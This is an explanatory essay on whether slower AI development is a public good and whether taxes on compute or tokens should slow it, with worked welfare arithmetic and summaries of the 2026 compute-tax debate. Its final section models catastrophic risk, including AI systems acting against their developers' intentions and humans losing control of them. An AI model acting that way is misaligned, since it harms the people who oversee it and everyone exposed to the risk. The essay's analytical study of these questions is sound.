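# Is slower AI development a public good, and what follows for taxes on AI?

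## What is a public good, and what is a tax meant to regulate?

A tax on artificial intelligence (AI) is a charge on something that goes into AI systems or comes out of them, such as chips, data centres, electricity, data, sales or profits. Governments have levied few such taxes so far. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, lists options that include fees on data centres' water use and levies on employers who automate. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, consider the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

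Many of the proposals are meant to raise money. One bill, described in Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (*Fortune*, 2026), would tax AI output and spend the proceeds on housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. Other people want a tax to slow AI's arrival. Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics, has called a tax on computing power a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation", a remark that Albrecht quotes and attacks in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*. People with either aim can support the same tax. The Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer*, a libertarian critique, distinguishes supporters who want to slow the adoption of AI from those who want to rebuild the tax code for an economy that AI dominates.

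Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, complain that the debate has moved on to which tax to adopt before lawmakers have settled what they are trying to do. If a tax is meant to slow AI down, the first question is whether a slower pace is good for people who have no say in setting it. The economic concept to start with is the public good.

### The two tests

Economists call a good public if nobody can keep others from having it and one person's use leaves as much for everyone else. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, something that benefits the public, and it implies less approval. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, Paul Samuelson supplied the test about use in 1954 and Richard Musgrave added the one about exclusion a few years later. Rice fails both tests, because a shop can refuse to sell it and what one person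 eats is gone for everyone else. A film passes the test about use but fails the one about exclusion, because a cinema can turn away people without tickets. Nobody can fence off the ocean, so its fish pass the test about exclusion, but they fail the one about use because each fish can be caught only once.

The lighthouse is the classic example of a public good. One ship can use the light without dimming it for others, and the keeper cannot easily hide it from a captain who has not paid. Yet British lighthouses were often funded by dues that shipowners paid at the ports. So a public good need not come from the government, and someone may find a way to charge for it by tying it to something people can be refused, such as a berth.

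Nobody can opt out of a public good either. A pacifist gets the same army as everyone else. Because people want different things, a good can pass both tests and still leave some people worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a playground may be a "public bad" for some of its neighbours.

The pace of AI development, meaning how fast the most capable AI systems improve, passes both tests. Suppose the leading labs spend three years on an advance that they could have made in one. Everybody on Earth lives with the slower pace. No one can pay to have the advance sooner for themselves alone, and one person's benefit from the slower pace leaves no less of it for others. A faster pace would pass both tests for the same reasons, so the tests establish that people share a common pace but not which pace they should want.

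Access to AI is not a public good, because people can be excluded from it. A lab can keep its best model to itself or sell it only to some customers, and governments can restrict exports. But a lab cannot confine a catastrophe to its customers. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) draw on this difference in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. They think restrictions on technology transfer could divide the world into AI "haves" and "have-nots", while the risks remain global. However, they are discussing safety, which is different from slower development. They point out that some safety measures may themselves require advanced capabilities, in which case slowing everything down could delay the protection as well as the danger.

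The tests for a public good require only that nobody can be shut out of it, so people may get very different amounts of benefit or harm from it. The pace of AI development can therefore meet the tests even though a software engineer feels it sooner than a shepherd. Most public goods are shared unequally. For example, a fire brigade in Lower Manhattan does not protect the Bronx.

### Three claims in one phrase

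When someone calls slower AI development a public good, they are usually making three claims at once:

- Everyone shares the pace.
- A slower pace is better on balance, adding up the gains and losses of everyone it touches.
- Labs will slow down too little unless governments act.

Each of these three claims can be true while the other two are false. Suppose AI progress carried almost no danger, and every year of it brought forward treatments for common diseases. Everyone would still live with the same pace of development, but slowing it would make people worse off, and no government would have reason to do so.

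Slowness can be better without meeting any of the other conditions on the list. The example has to be a single user of AI, because the pace at the frontier is necessarily common to everyone. Suppose a hospital takes a year to introduce a diagnostic system that it could have switched on in a month, so that its staff can learn to catch the system's errors. The delay is worth it, and the benefit goes to the hospital's own patients. The hospital, which is held responsible for its mistakes, takes the time without being legally required to.

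The claim about governments is harder to isolate, because "too little" means less than some target, and the target can be wrong. Suppose a parliament wants its schools to adopt AI tutors gradually, but sellers will not hold back unless a law makes them. Without a law, adoption will slow less than parliament wants. Yet the tutors might be good for pupils, in which case the delay would do harm, and schools abroad can still adopt them as fast as they like.

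What does "better on balance" mean when people disagree? The standard rule for a public good is to add up what each person would pay for it and compare the total with the cost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through a case with two people, Bob and Sally, and a good that costs 150. If Sally would pay up to 100 and Bob up to 51, the total is 151 and the good is (just) worth having. If they split the bill equally, Bob pays 75 for something worth 51 to him and ends up 24 worse off. With the pace of AI, some of the numbers are below zero: a patient waiting for a drug might pay to prevent a slowdown. The rule for *n* people is then

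*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ > *c*,

where each *v* is what one person would give for a slower pace, negative for those who would give something to avoid it, and *c* is the cost of bringing the slowdown about, over and above the losses already in the *v*'s. A slowdown can satisfy this and still hurt a lot of people, who may never see compensation. The rule also inherits whatever mistakes people make. Someone who wrongly believes there is no foreign threat will bid too little for an army, and bids for slower AI depend on beliefs about danger that are at least as shaky. People not yet born make no bids at all.

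Bob and Sally also show why a shared benefit tends to produce a shortfall. Neither would pay 150 alone, so without an arrangement between them, nobody buys the good. Blomquist and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI companies, which bear the full cost of their safety measures but collect only part of the benefit. (Labs may also wait for one another to go first, which is a separate problem.) This is only a loose tendency. In laboratory games where students can contribute to a common pot, contributions are typically 40% to 60% of the best possible total, and they decline as the game goes on. A lab that expected to bear most of the cost of its own accidents might slow down enough without outside pressure.

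### External effects and the purposes of a tax

An external cost is a harm that an activity causes to people other than those who decide on it, and that the price does not reflect. For example, factory smoke makes the neighbours cough, and neither the factory nor its customers pay for that. An external benefit is a gain to others that the price does not reflect, as when a beekeeper's bees pollinate the orchard next door and the orchard's owner gets a better crop for free. Pollination need not be a public good, so an activity can have external effects without providing one. The case for a tax on AI therefore does not depend on whether slower AI development passes the two tests for a public good.

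AI development plausibly has both external costs and external benefits. Faivre and Cen count catastrophic risk as a cost because firms capture the gains from building the most advanced systems, while the danger is spread across society and future generations. Firms therefore don't account for that danger when they make decisions about scaling and release, though Faivre and Cen concede that the probabilities are speculative. A lab creates an external benefit when its methods spread to a medical researcher it has never dealt with, because it cannot charge for that benefit. Some effects on other people are not external. For example, Faivre and Cen say that replacing workers with machines is not in itself an external effect, though they think it has spillovers that are, such as the loss of payroll taxes that pay for public services.

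In *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence?*, Avi-Yonah (2025), a tax scholar at the University of Michigan, gives taxes three purposes: raising revenue, redistributing from rich to poor, and regulating, which means encouraging some behaviour and discouraging other behaviour. Avi-Yonah estimates that the first two would need about 150 of the American tax code's roughly 5,000 pages, and that regulation accounts for the rest. Duties on petrol and cigarettes are familiar examples of regulatory taxes. A cigarette duty is meant to make smoking expensive enough that some people quit.

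A single tax can serve more than one of these purposes. American fuel taxes, for example, also pay for most federal highway spending. But the purposes require conflicting designs. A revenue tax should change behaviour as little as possible, because people who avoid it by doing something less useful are worse off and the treasury gets nothing. A regulatory tax fails if it doesn't change behaviour. Avi-Yonah even says that "the ideal regulatory tax raises zero revenue", since the behaviour it targets would have disappeared.

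That is right for behaviour that should disappear, but most external costs come from useful activities. A corrective tax, also called a Pigouvian tax after the economist Arthur Pigou, equals the external cost of one more unit of the activity. If an extra tonne of a factory's output does £5 of damage to the neighbours, the tax is £5 a tonne. The factory stops producing the output that is worth less to it than the tax, and the treasury collects the tax on the rest.

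Not every regulatory tax on AI is meant to slow its development. Avi-Yonah's proposal would tie the tax rate on an AI system's income to an index of the harm the system does. *Taxation of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (Avi-Yonah, Salama and colleagues, 2025) sets out the proposal at length. The harms in the lecture include invented facts and copyright infringement. A company could lower its tax by fixing those problems while improving its models as fast as before.

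### Slowing what?

"Slowing AI" can mean slower development, where the most capable systems improve less quickly, or slower deployment, where customers and firms take up existing systems less quickly. Either can happen without the other. If the labs stopped improving their models, businesses could still spend years finding uses for existing ones. Slower deployment is much less of a public good than slower development, because a country can limit the use of AI in its own courts or schools even if its neighbours adopt it quickly.

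Another option is to stop development. The best-known proposal, the Future of Life Institute's open letter, asked for a six-month halt to training models more capable than GPT-4. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof, who is unsure whether slowing is or ever will be desirable, treats pauses and slowdowns as differing only in degree. The difference matters more for taxes than this suggests, because a firm can always pay a tax and continue. A tax is therefore a natural way to slow an activity but can't reliably halt it.

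What a tax slows depends on what is taxed. Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI systems. The same kinds of chip do both jobs, so a tax on all compute falls on both a lab's experiments and a customer's use of a chatbot. Research compute is the part that a lab uses to make more capable models. felipecalerof estimates that only about 10% of it goes to final training runs, which produce the models that labs sell.

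Tokens are the pieces of text, often a word or part of a word, that a model reads or writes. Companies commonly charge for AI by the token, so tokens are convenient to tax at the point of sale. But a lab's internal experiments involve no sale, so a token tax affects deployment directly and development only indirectly, for instance by reducing the income that pays for research.

The case for a tax to slow AI development has to start with a belief about whether people outside the labs would be better or worse off if the next advance came later. That belief implies that each additional unit of research compute has a net cost or benefit for people who did not choose it. If the net effect is a cost, the corrective tax equals that cost. If it is a benefit, the same reasoning supports a subsidy. If it is close to zero, the only reasons left to tax AI development are revenue and redistribution.

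## How can the same AI tax be wasteful on one belief and useful on another?

Suppose a government taxes research compute, and everyone agrees on how much the labs will cut back. Whether the tax is useful or wasteful still depends on how each unit of compute affects outsiders, as an example with made-up numbers shows.

### A tax of £20 on research compute

In this example, we rank the units of research compute that labs might use from most to least useful. A unit's private net benefit is its value to the lab and the people it trades with, minus the cost of the chips and electricity. The *q*-th unit has a private net benefit of £(100 − *q*), so the 1st unit's is £99, the 50th's is £50 and the 100th's is zero. Without a tax, labs use 100 units, because a 101st would lose them money.

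If the labs pay a tax of *t* on each unit, they keep only the units whose private net benefit is at least *t*, so they use 100 − *t* units. At a tax of £20, they use 80 units and give up 20.

The 20 units the labs give up were worth between nothing and about £20 each, or £10 on average, so the labs lose £200. (This assumes labs can buy fractions of a unit. If they can buy only whole units, the loss is £190.) For any tax *t*, the labs give up *t* units worth an average of £*t*/2 each, so they lose £*t*²/2.

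Outsiders may gain from the cut. If each unit does them *e* pounds of harm, giving up *t* units spares them *et*. Subtract the labs' loss and

change in welfare = *et* − *t*²/2.

The term *e* includes everything a person believes about how slower development affects outsiders, including the danger, the disruption to workers and the delayed treatments. If outsiders get more benefit than harm from each unit, *e* is negative.

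The formula leaves out the tax revenue. At £20 a unit, the labs pay £1,600 on the 80 units they keep. The tax cuts their private net benefits from £5,000 to £3,200, a loss of £1,800. But £1,600 of that goes to the treasury, which can spend it on schools or hand it back to voters, so only £200 is lost to everyone. Economists call the £1,600 a transfer because it changes who has the money but not the total. Leaving it out assumes that the government does something useful with the money and that a pound counts the same whoever has it. Someone who thinks a pound does more good as a nurse's wages than as a lab's profits has a reason to like the tax apart from slowing AI.

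Here is the same £20 tax on four beliefs about the harm:

| Harm to outsiders per unit (*e*) | Harm avoided | Private benefit lost | Revenue | Change in welfare | Best tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £20 | £400 | £200 | £1,600 | +£200 | £20 |
| £10 | £200 | £200 | £1,600 | 0 | £10 |
| 0 | 0 | £200 | £1,600 | −£200 | 0 |
| −£20 (a benefit) | −£400 | £200 | £1,600 | −£600 | −£20 (a subsidy) |

The treasury collects £1,600 in every row, so nobody could tell from the receipts whether the tax had done good or harm.

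If a tax of *t* rises by a pound, the labs drop one more unit, which was worth about *t* to them and did outsiders *e* of harm. The increase raises welfare only while *e* is larger than *t*, so welfare is highest where *t* = *e*. With a harm of £20, a £20 tax raises welfare by £200, a £30 tax by £150, and a £40 tax by nothing.

A tax that isn't set at the best rate can still be better than no tax. The units that labs give up are worth *t*/2 on average, so the tax is worth having whenever *e* is more than *t*/2. Someone who puts the harm at £11 per unit would prefer a tax of £11, but should still choose a £20 tax over none, because it gains £20 overall. Someone who puts the harm at £9 should reject the £20 tax, because it loses £20 overall. Both think research compute does harm, but that belief alone is not enough to justify a particular tax.

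Small taxes cost little because the first units they remove were barely worth having. A £2 tax costs the labs £2 in lost benefits, a hundredth of what the £20 tax costs. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), which analyses a tax on firms that automate jobs, concludes that even an imprecise tax does some good, because the loss grows with the square of the gap between private and social cost. This holds only if the harm is real. If *e* is zero, every tax loses something, and if *e* is negative, even a tiny tax moves development in the wrong direction.

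The same result holds in richer models. *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation* (Choi and Connell, 2026) extends a standard model of automation and compares a world where AI mostly replaces workers with one where it mostly makes them more productive. A tax designed for either world causes large losses in the other.

### Why economists object to taxing compute

The economists who attack compute taxes rely mainly on two results, one about inputs and one about capital. Compute is both.

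A tax on inputs can push firms into more expensive methods. Suppose an insurer can process its claims with £100 of compute or £110 of clerks' time. It will use compute, but a 20% tax on compute would raise that price to £120, so it would switch to clerks. The economy would then spend £110 of resources on a job that it could have done for £100, and the tax would raise no money. A sales tax on insurance policies would avoid this, because the insurer would owe it however it processed the claims and so would still choose the cheaper method. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved more generally in 1971 that, under fairly broad assumptions, a government that can tax final goods should not tax firms' inputs, even if it cares about redistribution. Economists call this production efficiency.

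Taxes on inputs also accumulate across stages of production. Michel (2026), in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that the final burden depends on how many stages a product goes through. Two products that use the same amount of compute can then be taxed differently for no good reason.

But the tax can improve the insurer's choice if compute has an external cost. Suppose £100 of compute does £15 of harm to outsiders. Its full cost is then £115, so the clerks are cheaper at £110, and the tax has moved the insurer to the better choice. The production efficiency result applies to economies where prices already reflect what inputs cost everyone.

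The objection to taxing capital depends on the distinction between normal returns and rents. An investor who can earn 7% elsewhere will pay for a data centre only if they expect to earn about 7% from it, after allowing for risk. That 7% is the normal return, the least the investor needs to go ahead. Economists call anything above it rent. A government can tax the rent and the data centre will still be built, but if it taxes the normal return, the investor may put the money somewhere else or spend it.

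Taxing the normal return also penalises waiting, and the penalty compounds. £100 saved at 5% grows to £432 in 30 years, but a 40% tax on each year's return cuts the saver's rate to 3% and the final sum to £243. A person who spends the £100 today loses nothing. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) show that in their model a government can always make some people better off and nobody worse off by replacing a tax on capital income with a higher tax on consumption and adjusting its other taxes. The proof assumes, among other things, that people can borrow freely and that their relative earning power never changes. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that not all economists accept the advice to tax consumption instead. Diamond, for example, would tax capital income, including the normal return.

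According to TaxProf Blog, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel have argued that advanced robotics and AI would undermine the usual case against taxing capital, which is that workers need machines to be productive. Albrecht, an economist at the International Center for Law & Economics, replied that the case holds until robots have completely replaced workers.

Korinek and Lockwood think the answer depends on timing. In their stage 1, AI displaces workers but people are still the consumers, so governments should tax consumption. A token tax that exempted businesses would fit this approach. In stage 2, AI systems own most capital and reinvest most of what they produce. Little of that output reaches human consumers, so a consumption tax would miss most of it, and a compute tax might become important. In a simple version of their model, the best tax rate on AI-owned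 capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists commonly put at about 4%.

*The future of tax policy* (2026), an article for general readers, firmly opposes compute taxes for now and compares them to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". Korinek, a co-author, has an unpaid seat on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, which had no input into the article. The comparison has become popular with opponents of compute taxes. Albrecht repeats it, and the Reason Foundation uses it specifically against people who want to slow AI down.

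This argument doesn't count against Korinek and Lockwood. In the first footnote of their working paper, they write that it "focuses on taxation as a revenue-raising mechanism". They set aside the use of taxes to steer behaviour, and they list external costs of AI development, including existential risks, among the things they do not analyse. Their steel comparison is also about revenue. They call such a tax self-defeating because it could slow the growth that governments need "to fund public priorities". Their verdict is right for the row of the table where *e* is zero, in which the £20 tax wastes £200.

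Someone who believes *e* is £20 can accept every theorem in the paper. Korinek and Lockwood themselves list taxing external costs among their lessons for current tax systems, noting that it can make an economy more efficient but raises limited revenue. They also report work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz in which, when redistribution is costly, a government may do better to depart from production efficiency and use taxes to discourage technologies that replace workers. They say similar insights hold for compute taxes.

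The two purposes lead to different tax designs. Their guidance for a compute tax is to exempt AI development and tax AI systems that act as independent economic entities. Someone who wants slower development would start by taxing development.

### Johnson, Albrecht and the debate of spring 2026

Compute taxes became a mainstream topic within a few months. According to PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026), Korinek told the *Wall Street Journal* that six months earlier one would have heard of the idea only in "very select circles". The *Journal* article, *What Is a 'Compute Tax' and Why Is the Idea Gaining Traction?*, appeared on 6 May, according to the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative. Simon Johnson backed the idea in the same article.

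Johnson's endorsement of a compute tax was a little milder than the usual quotation suggests. In Michel's fuller version, the tax is "a sensible policy lever to consider in order to slow down automation". Albrecht's version leaves out the words about considering it. In both versions, Johnson is talking about slowing deployment, not development. The arithmetic is the same for both aims, except that for deployment the units are compute that does people's jobs rather than compute that labs use for research.

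Albrecht replied on 4 June. He agrees that a compute tax would slow automation, but opposes it because of the argument about inputs and capital, and for practical reasons. He objects that the tax base is small and can move abroad, and that compute is hard to define. A chip that trains a language model presumably counts, but it is unclear whether one that renders a video game does. He concedes that Johnson may be right if you "just hate AI and want less of it".

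Supporting an AI tax has little to do with hating AI. In the example, a person who puts the harm at £20 per unit wants labs to keep using 80 of their 100 units. The same person would oppose a tax of £100 per unit, which would end research and lower welfare by £3,000.

Albrecht suggests that compute may benefit outsiders, in which case the best tax is a subsidy. He then backs away from arguing from external effects, because people could justify anything by asserting that AI is wonderful or that it will kill everyone. That worry is reasonable, since nobody has measured *e* and Johnson's quoted remark doesn't include a number. But judging the tax by output and market surplus, as Albrecht does, amounts to setting *e* at zero, which is also a belief about AI and needs as much defending as setting it at £20.

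Other critics do object to the goal of slowing AI. Bloomberg's editorial *Taxing Artificial Intelligence Would Be a Big Mistake* (2026) accepts that job losses are a real problem but still calls it wrong to try "to hold back the tide". According to PYMNTS, Yale economist Pascual Restrepo told the *Journal* that more expensive computing would also slow drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection. These claims concern what outsiders would lose, so they bear directly on *e*. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, treats slowing AI and protecting the tax base as one argument, which makes it harder to tell which of the two an objection defeats.

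Bayesian Investor, a blogger Albrecht criticises, had a fiscal emergency in mind rather than slowing AI or raising ordinary revenue. In a reply, *Compute Tax* (2026), the blogger grants that the tax is inefficient in normal times, but asks what a government should do if its better taxes already raise nearly all they can and it still risks a debt spiral. In such an emergency, a pound in the treasury is worth more than a pound elsewhere. The £20 tax destroys £200 to raise £1,600, so with *e* = 0 it still breaks even if the difference is 12.5p. A treasury with a less wasteful tax available should use that one first.

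The example also assumes that labs start out untaxed and unsubsidised. Ramzanali says that preferential tax policies partly fund today's AI boom, and Korinek and Lockwood note that a firm that can write off equipment early and deduct interest may face a negative tax rate on investments made with borrowed money. If the government paid labs £10 a unit, they would use 110 units, and the last ten would cost more than they were worth. Ending the subsidy would gain £50 even if *e* were zero, so people who favour slowing AI and people who think it has no external effects could agree on ending it.

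Experts disagree about whether American firms get such a subsidy. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, told the *Journal* that companies pay less tax in total if they replace workers with machines, and suggested fixing that before creating a new tax. Michel disagrees. He says that immediate write-offs only give equipment the same tax treatment that wages already get, and that by most careful measures labour and capital carry similar tax burdens.

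### How much should the taxed activity respond?

In the example so far, each extra pound of tax has driven out one unit. Let it drive out *b* units instead. Labs then use 100 − *bt* units, revenue is *t*(100 − *bt*), and the change in welfare is *b*(*et* − *t*²/2). With the tax still at £20:

| Units lost per £1 of tax (*b*) | Units used | Revenue | Change in welfare if *e* = £20 | Change in welfare if *e* = 0 |
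|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98 | £1,960 | +£20 | −£20 |
| 1 | 80 | £1,600 | +£200 | −£200 |
| 2 | 60 | £1,200 | +£400 | −£400 |

So a revenue tax collects the most and wastes the least on something that barely responds to it, such as unimproved land, which nobody can move or make less of, while a corrective tax does the most good where the response is strong. A stronger response makes the tax's net benefit or net loss larger, but doesn't change which of the two it is. Whatever *b* is, the tax is worth having only if *e* is more than *t*/2, and the best rate is *e*.

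A standard complaint about compute taxes, which Michel makes, is that their base is too small and too elastic. He cites an optimistic projection of $1.4 trillion in AI spending for the next year, and observes that even a 100% tax that changed nobody's behaviour would not cover the current federal deficit. That is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to pay for a basic income this way. For someone who wants slower development, a small base is no drawback and an elastic one is an advantage, provided that the compute lost from the base is not used elsewhere. If the harm is global, moving a lab's chips to Canada does not reduce it. The tax also does little to slow development if labs learn to make the same progress with fewer chips, and Gordon and Patel expect the base of a tax on training compute to shrink as training becomes more efficient.

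Gordon and Patel conclude that slowing AI and raising revenue "pull in opposite directions". They are right about the choice of what to tax, but once a government has chosen, raising the tax serves both aims up to a point. In the original example, raising it from £20 to £40 cuts research compute further and increases revenue from £1,600 to £2,400. Revenue peaks at £2,500 when the tax is £50, and a higher tax slows AI more but raises less money. The waste grows faster than the revenue. If *e* is zero, doubling the tax from £20 to £40 quadruples the loss from £200 to £800, which is why economists who want revenue prefer low rates on broad bases.

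In *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, proposes taxing AI companies on their tokens and computing power, both to slow the loss of jobs and to fund a public employment programme. He calls slower adoption "a feature as much as a bug" and would adjust the rate until the programme creates jobs as fast as AI eliminates them. But a rate that funds the programme may be far from the external cost. If the programme needed £1,600, a tax of either £20 or £80 a unit would raise it, because at the higher rate the labs would pay four times as much on a quarter of the units. For someone who puts the harm at £20 a unit, the £20 tax produces a net gain of £200 and the £80 tax a net loss of £1,600.

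## Does slower progress make a catastrophe less likely?

In the last section, *e* was the harm that a unit of research compute does to outsiders. Many people who want slower AI think most of that harm is the chance of a catastrophe, such as humans permanently losing control of AI systems. They still need an argument that a slower pace reduces that chance. Slower progress would leave it unchanged if each advance carries the same risk at any pace, and would raise it if the risk builds up with time spent at a dangerous stage.

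### Danger that builds up and danger from each advance

The hazard is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Monthly hazards add up. At 1% a month, the cumulative hazard after a year is 0.12, and the probability of a catastrophe is about 11%, a little less than 12% because the catastrophe can happen only once. The general rule is

probability = 1 − exp(−cumulative hazard),

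where exp is the exponential function.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of danger in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). State hazard builds up for as long as the world stays vulnerable. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives the example of asteroid strikes, which become more likely the longer one waits. Step hazard comes from a single event, such as the creation of the first AI far more capable than people. This hazard doesn't grow while the world waits for the event.

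AI could bring both state hazard and step hazard. The longer an AI system is in use, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions, which is state hazard. Training a stronger system, whose properties nobody knows yet, adds step hazard.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the current system adds 0.001 of state hazard a month and training the next one adds a step hazard of 0.02. If the lab takes ten months to make the advance, the total is 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03. If it takes twenty months, the total is 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04. Slowing down adds ten months of state hazard and leaves the step hazard unchanged. To bring the total back to 0.03, work done in the extra ten months would have to halve the step hazard.

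The example assumes that an advance is equally dangerous however fast the lab makes it. A rushed advance might be more dangerous, because people have less time to check each change before the next one arrives. To allow for this, let the monthly hazard be proportional to speed raised to some power *z*. At half speed an advance takes twice as many months, so its total danger is multiplied by 2 × (½)ᶻ. If *z* is 1, speed makes no difference. If *z* is 2, halving the speed halves the danger. If *z* is ½, halving the speed raises the danger by 41%, because the monthly hazard falls by only 29% while the number of months doubles.

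The economist Charles Jones has used models in which *z* is 1, which he compares to Russian roulette. Pulling the trigger once a year instead of once a month doesn't make any pull safer. A player who stops early avoids the remaining pulls, but a tax can't reliably stop a lab. If *z* is 1, a tax could postpone a catastrophe without making it less likely, though the delay would be worth something to the people who live longer.

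### The case for going faster

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that people who care about humanity's long-run survival should usually want faster technological progress. In their simplest model, the hazard depends only on the level of technology, and civilisation passes through each level once. If the hazard never falls towards zero, a catastrophe is eventually certain at any pace. If it does fall towards zero, faster progress reduces the time spent at dangerous levels. Stopping progress for ever makes a catastrophe almost certain, because even a small constant risk accumulates over time.

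Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue that richer people will give up more consumption for safety, so the hazard can rise and later fall even if every new technology is dangerous in itself. Economists have made a similar argument about pollution. Faster growth would therefore lead societies to spend heavily on safety sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that governments weigh safety against consumption sensibly, and they acknowledge that bad policy could reduce or reverse the result.

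In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". A business newsletter, 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), argues that this refutes the case for pausing, because waiting only lengthens exposure. But the proof that standing still ends in disaster applies only to standing still permanently. A one-year pause adds one year of state hazard, which may be large or small.

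In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustration, which sets today's hazard from all technology at 0.1% a year, a ten-year leap forward raises the probability of survival only slightly, from about 65% to 65.7%. They also cite an estimate that natural causes such as asteroids have less than a one in 870,000 chance of ending humanity each year. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* points out that a very capable AI might protect humanity from every other danger, so delaying it prolongs those dangers. At 0.1% a year, a one-year delay would lower the probability of survival by about a tenth of a percentage point. Anyone who thinks a year of careful work could reduce the danger from AI by even one percentage point should accept the delay.

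The argument also applies only if all technologies speed up together, including vaccines and other protections. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample themselves. Let the hazard be the level of technology divided by (1 + *t*)², where *t* is time, so that the world gets safer each year at any given level of technology. If technology stays at its starting level of 1, the cumulative hazard is 1 and humanity has a 37% chance of surviving. If technology grows with the square root of 1 + *t*, the chance is 14%. If it grows in proportion to 1 + *t* or faster, a catastrophe is certain.

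Slowing AI is more likely to reduce the risk of catastrophe if protection comes mainly from years of research and institution-building, which would continue anyway, than if it comes mainly from more advanced AI, which would also be delayed.

### How much is an extra month worth?

Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, puts state hazard, step hazard and safety research into one model. It covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. During this period AI speeds up the research that produces its successors. The monthly hazard is

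hazard = (*h* + *k* × speed) × exp(−*S*).

Here *h* is the state hazard of the current system, *k* is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, speed is the capability gained per month, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, including methods for giving models the goals their developers intend, seeing what happens inside them and testing them. When *S* is zero, exp(−*S*) is 1 and the formula works like the ten-month example. At half speed, the step term is half as large but lasts twice as long, while the state term stays the same size and also lasts twice as long.

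In Gan's scenario, a lab uses 5% of its compute for safety research, which adds 0.086 to *S* each month, or 1.03 in a year. Since exp(−1.03) is about 0.36, a year's research cuts the hazard of every later system to 36% of what it would have been. A second year would cut it to 13%.

The value of a month is the reduction in total hazard from one more month of delay. For a lab that pauses and later continues at the same pace as before, it is approximately

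(safety knowledge gained in the month × hazard still ahead) − state hazard of the current system.

At the start of the takeoff period, the remaining hazard is 1.39, which corresponds to a 75% probability of catastrophe, and the first system's state hazard is only 0.002 a month. The value of a month is therefore 0.086 × 1.39 − 0.002, or about 0.117, which lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 3 percentage points.

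The result depends on what the lab does during the pause. The table shows the effect of a one-month pause at the start, calculated from Gan's formula. The last column gives the point in the 18-month takeoff period after which a pause would increase the danger.

| Use of compute during the pause | Speed of safety learning | Change in probability of catastrophe | Pausing helps until |
|---|---|---|---|
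| Research compute moves to safety | 2.16 times the usual | −6.6 points | month 16.7 |
| Safety research continues as usual | the usual | −3.0 points | month 15.9 |
| All compute serves customers | half the usual | −1.4 points | month 14.8 |
| Any, if nobody learns anything | zero | +0.06 points | never |

Gan assumes that half of ordinary safety learning needs no dedicated compute, so labs still learn something when all their compute serves customers. They might do so by studying how their existing models behave. Near the end, pauses stop helping because the current system is very dangerous to keep running and little hazard remains ahead.

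In the bottom row, a month of delay has negative value at every date because it adds state hazard and nothing offsets it. Half of the hazard in Gan's scenario is state hazard. If all of it were state hazard and the total danger stayed at 75%, the first system would be twice as dangerous to keep running and the loss would double. Slowing research has a similar effect. Gan considers a rule that caps research at 7.7% of a lab's compute, down from 50%, which lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to 30. If safety research achieves nothing, that rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

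Learning more about safety over time isn't always enough to make delay worthwhile. Suppose every system in the takeoff period is equally dangerous and advancing from one to the next adds no danger of its own. Growing safety knowledge then makes each month safer than the last, but it does so on the same dates whatever the pace of development. Slower progress only adds another month of risk at the end. Delay helps only if more dangerous systems or dangerous steps lie ahead, so that safety knowledge can improve before developers reach them.

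This also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period, for example because a highly capable AI that is still under control helps make its successors safe. If the final systems stayed dangerous for decades, reaching them a month later would not add a month of exposure in the same way, so late delays would be worth more.

### Where the numbers come from

The size of these effects is based on judgment, not measurement. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group gives these figures "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about both how fast takeoff will be and how hard it is to make AI safe. It also supposes that a government could cut the probability of catastrophe to about 40% by having outside assessors estimate each company's risk and capping that risk.

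Gan uses the 40% to set the productivity of safety research. Gan treats the whole regime as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates that safety knowledge must grow at 0.086 a month for the pause to have that effect. The first system adds 0.018 of hazard during the pause, and the hazard after the pause falls from 1.39 to 0.49. The total of 0.51 corresponds to a 40% probability.

Gan chose the rate of learning to make a year's pause cut the danger from 75% to 40%, so the model can't be evidence that a pause would have that effect. The mapping may also overstate the effect of delay. Under the regime that the AI Futures Project describes, companies would withdraw misaligned models, choose safer but more expensive designs and pay for closer monitoring. Some of those measures would reduce danger even without a delay.

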